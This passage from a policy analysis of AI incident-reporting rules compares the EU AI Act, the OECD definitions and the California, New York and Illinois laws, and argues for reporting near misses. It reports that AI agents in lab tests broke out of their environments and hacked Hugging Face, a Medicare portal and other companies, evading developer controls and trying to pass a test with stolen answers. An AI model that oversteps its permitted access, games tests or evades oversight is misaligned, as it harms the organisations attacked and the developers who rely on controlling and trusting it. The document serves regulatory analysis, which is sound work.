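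The last sentence of Article 2(8), which states that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, helps the Commission less than it might seem. An agent attacking a live company is acting in the real world, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Legislators had planned field trials in mind, whereas OpenAI was running what was meant to be a sealed test.

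Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". This suggests that legislators expected providers to report some incidents that happen before release. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles, and the phrase could also refer to further development of a model already on the market.

The best argument for applying the Act to the Hugging Face incident is that one of the models involved may already have been on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model reaches the market. Arnold and Llerena distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the unreleased model that took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption did not cover its test, however well OpenAI had isolated it. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but a lesser role by Sol could still count as involvement. And if both models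 came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. The dispute might therefore depend less on the meaning of "escape" than on release dates and training records that the AI Office can demand.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission should explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He said that assessing incidents one by one was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Lagodinsky's position is more useful to a company deciding whether to report, because Uuk describes a bad result without showing that the Act's text avoids it.

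### Requests for information

In the Commission's first public response on reporting, on 7 September, Regnier warned that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and said companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The AI Office had begun to use its new powers by then, though accounts differ on when and how.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. This fits what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that week. She described two sets of requests. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluators' access and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright. Later reports often merged the two, giving the impression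 that the Commission had questioned 30 companies about the hacking incidents.

In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). That is probably why some accounts date the requests to October. Constantin reports that in remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, she described the first requests in much the same terms as in August, including the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

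The Commission later asked the two companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about numbers suggests that the AI Office did not trust the existing reports to be complete.

Companies must answer a request for information, and the Commission can eventually fine them if they don't, but a request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach or even opened a case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word but can mislead readers about the legal stage.

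On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced proceedings by 6 December.

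Even if the Commission brings a case, the case may not settle what counts as a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could pursue that charge under the separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without proving that either company should have filed a report. It would still have to address the research exemption.

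Scannell told MLex that the AI Office can ultimately only fine providers, because it cannot keep a model off the European market. This slightly understates its powers, since the Commission can also request a recall, but he is right that a fine is the main sanction if the provider refuses.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI from the start treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident and the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. When it confirmed the wiki incident, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events.

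On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment more quickly and disclosed further cases, Euractiv reported. The promise goes beyond the Act, which requires a report only if there is a listed harm or, on the Commission's reading, a serious security breach. OpenAI's framework covers unexpected behaviour whether or not it leads to either, and it involves telling the public, whereas reports to the AI Office are confidential. Under such a policy, OpenAI would have reason to publish an episode like the wiki even if it did not have to report it to the AI Office.

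A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and the AI Office cannot fine it for breaking one. The policy also leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as misalignment and does not bind its competitors. Before the framework came out, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, called for wider disclosure laws in comments to Fortune, so that the public would learn of the next incident whichever company caused it.

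## Near misses and the rival definitions of the OECD and US states

The definitions closest to the EU's come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and from California, New York and Illinois. The OECD has a category for events that could have caused harm but did not. The three states mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. The Hugging Face breach is an incident under the OECD's definition, but California officials did not consider it reportable.

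### The OECD's incidents and hazards

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions the OECD settled on after comparing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and the paper expressly counts near misses as hazards.

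Each term has a more severe version. A serious AI incident involves a death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a serious violation of rights. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes or to an "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society.

The OECD modelled its definition of a serious incident on the draft AI Act, so its list of harms is close to the Act's. But the OECD's definition is broader in ways that matter for general-purpose models. It covers harm from developing a system, even before wide release, and harm from any misuse. It also allows several small incidents to count together as a serious one. It treats financial and reputational harm to an organisation as harm to property, whereas the Commission's draft guidance mainly covers damage to the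 property itself.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns these definitions into a reporting form with 29 fields. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The severity field runs from hazard to disaster, so the same form works for a near miss and a catastrophe. Anyone can submit a report, including victims and the developer's own staff. The date and the names of the system and its developer are optional, which is reasonable for a public database, but a regulator would need them to check whether a company had met a deadline.

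The framework is meant for monitoring and is designed to feed the AI Incidents Monitor, an OECD database that has so far drawn on news reports, and to make countries' records comparable. It complements national law, and the OECD's listing, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, marks it "Non-binding", so no company has to report anything under it. A broad definition has few drawbacks when nobody can be fined for ignoring it, and the OECD leaves each country to decide which incidents and hazards to cover. The definitions therefore give the EU terms it can use for near misses, but they are weak evidence that reporting near misses should be compulsory.

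### Critical safety incidents in three US states

The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the AI framework that the White House presented to companies in August 2026 contained no process for public incident reporting.

State law fills part of the gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All three require reports of "critical safety incidents", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definitions closely follow the other two. The term covers four events, listed here from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025).

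| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
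| A model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The first and third events must be reported if even one person is injured. But if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, whereas the EU Code requires a report within five days. A model that escaped its developer's control could also cause $500 million in damage without triggering a report, unless it had deceived the developer.

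California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York's bill, as published by the State Senate, gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. The reasonable-belief trigger resembles the EU Code's "reasonable likelihood" and makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

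In California and Illinois, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident, so it does not cover every near miss. For example, if a model has escaped and might kill someone tomorrow, the rule does not apply unless the escape has already injured someone or meets the deception clause.

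The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York originally planned a broader duty that covered any incident demonstrating an increased risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. This would have included some near misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, less than four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That version brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

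The state laws are clearer than the AI Act on unreleased models. They apply to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not it is on the market, so the EU's argument over the research exemption has no real counterpart there. California's reporting form also includes a question on whether the incident involved internal use. Otherwise, the form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The EU Code requires much more in an initial report.

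### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The table shows how each definition applies to the breach. Where it gives two dates, the deadline depends on whether OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 16 or 21 July.

| Definition | Reportable? | Relevant words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Probably not | "Serious harm to property" | Without undue delay |
| Commission guidelines and EU Code | Yes, unless the research exemption applies | Serious cybersecurity breach | 21 or 26 July under the Code |
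| OECD | An AI incident, but nobody has to report it | Harm to property, including financial harm | None |
| California | No, according to state officials | Deception clause | 31 July or 5 August, if it applied |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet in force; same answer likely | Deception clause | 19 or 24 July, if the laws had been in force |

Much of the difference is in how the definitions treat property damage. Bastians and Herbosch argue in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that "property" in the EU's rules on AI systems appears to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. California's definition includes intangible property, so stolen or corrupted data could count, but only as part of a loss above $1 billion. The OECD sets no minimum loss, so even the modest cost of cleaning up makes the attack an AI incident. The attack was arguably also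 a serious hazard, because agents that can break into one company might do far more damage at another.

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, 18 September 2026) reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena had already concluded in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could have required a report.

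Arnold and Llerena test the clause one element at a time. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But the agents may just have used every available means of solving the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The next element is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not design the test to elicit an attack on a real company.

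Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury or destruction. They may be underestimating how much the clause covers. The statute lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face agents did two of them: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The uncertainty about deception is a stronger reason to doubt that the clause applied.

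As Arnold and Llerena point out, the clause also has a practical flaw. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model was being deceptive, yet reports are meant to give the authorities information they don't have. A developer that is unsure can decide that the clause doesn't apply, and the state may never learn enough to disagree.

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. In one case they describe, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI reported the breach to the government a month after discovering it, in an email to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

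### The case for reporting near misses

When AI causes mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, the authorities will hear about it without a formal report. A reporting duty is more useful for events they would otherwise miss. Arnold and Llerena would therefore base the duty on how much an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and failed safeguards would qualify, even if they caused no harm.

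A near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster, because often only luck or somebody else's precautions prevented the harm. Suppose OpenAI's agents did try to exploit the flaw in RubyGems, and failed only because the registry had already fixed it. The agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failure to prevent it would have been the same if the attack had succeeded, but the EU Code would require a report only on the successful attack.

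Several proposals rely on this reasoning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It lists uses for the information, such as preventing repeat failures, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" group as aviation and civilian nuclear power and calls for mandatory reporting. But that regime would begin only after deployment, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

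Aviation is the usual precedent for near-miss reporting. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, much of the industry's safety record is due to its practice of analysing and archiving past accidents and incidents. The EU already requires near-miss reporting in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 covers events that could endanger an aircraft or a person if left uncorrected, and airlines generally have 72 hours to report them to the authorities.

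The comparison with aviation has limits. Many airlines fly the same few types of aircraft for decades, so a fault that one airline finds may well exist at another, but AI developers replace their models within months and reveal little about how they built them. Lessons about test environments, monitoring and internet access are the most likely to carry over, because developers handle these in broadly similar ways.

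The drafters of the EU Code dropped a similar rule for AI, and the final version mentions near misses only as data to include in a report on a serious incident. GovAI wants to make near misses reportable in their own right, as part of a package of seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
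- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

The second recommendation matters most for the EU. If the research exemption covers a test, adding near misses to the Code would not require developers to report a near miss that happens during the test. The recommendation on tracing agents addresses another weakness. A victim that cannot tell whose agent attacked it does not know which company to alert. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it could have refused.

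### Which near misses?

Microsoft's complaint that a near-miss duty would be unclear in scope was fair. Users constantly try to trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers, and almost any successful attempt "could plausibly" lead to harm. A rule that adopted the OECD's definition of a hazard unchanged would cover far too much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, recommends that those designing such rules "define incident reporting with precision".

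The best way to do that is to list specific events. The European Commission's list of reportable occurrences in aviation includes near collisions. A list for AI models could include escapes from a test environment, unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, attempts to disable monitoring, and theft of model weights. Arnold and Llerena likewise want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when they cause no harm. They would let regulators revise the scope over time, because some events will become too familiar to be worth reporting.

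EU cybersecurity law takes a narrower approach. Under NIS2, an incident can be significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss, but reporting near misses is voluntary. A similar rule for AI would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though it did limited harm. It would not cover a failed attack on RubyGems, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn about dangerous behaviour before it succeeds.

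### Volume, candour and security

Even a precise list could produce more reports than the AI Office can study. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential programme run by NASA, has received more than two million reports since 1976. Its staff screen them for urgent hazards and analyse only some in full. The AI Office would deal with far fewer companies, so its workload would depend mainly on how they reported repeated failures. It could ask for immediate reports of the most serious near misses and a periodic summary of the rest.

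The OECD's distinction between hazards and serious hazards could be a starting point for these tiers. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar trade-off, in which a law can cover more events if it asks for less information about each. They would reserve fast deadlines for the few incidents that need an emergency response. For other incidents, a company could send a short notice while it dealt with the problem and a full account afterwards. This answers most of Microsoft's concern that reporting would take staff away from real incidents.

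Legal risk is harder to address because the AI Office can investigate a company over what its report reveals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose. It also suggests that developers could make an upfront payment and recover it in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

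Aviation has a tested version of this protection. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA removes identifying details and has no power to punish pilots. The EU's AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the companies, so a similar arrangement would need a separate body to receive them or a binding limit on how the Commission could use them. The American evidence comes mostly from individuals reporting voluntarily, and a large company with lawyers and investors may respond differently.

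Protection should not always extend to the underlying failure. A company that reports promptly could receive a lower fine, or none for a first minor failure, but remain liable if it ignored repeated warnings. Otherwise a developer could keep reporting the same defect without fixing it. A duty to report near misses also needs minimum standards for monitoring, because companies that look harder will find more to report. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that where reporting depends on risk assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments.

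The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a softer option, in which developers brief governments voluntarily and both sides agree on what is useful to share. Such briefings can cover early or uncertain findings that would not fit on a form. But the Medicare and Gemini cases show how long companies may wait when the timing is up to them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other sectors and recommends combining mandatory and voluntary channels, which would keep the briefings without relying on them alone.

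Some reports would also be dangerous if they leaked. The agents in the Hugging Face case escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a full description could have helped other attackers exploit it until someone fixed it. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the AI Office must keep the reports it receives confidential. But hackers could still steal the reports, so developers should be able to leave out the technical details of a flaw until it is fixed.

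Keeping reports completely secret would defeat much of their purpose, because other developers could not learn from them. California will publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information starting in 2027, and Illinois must publish its first by 2029. The AI Office could issue something similar for the EU. However, so few companies build these models that removing a name may not hide who was involved. A useful description of the Hugging Face attack, for example, would immediately identify OpenAI.
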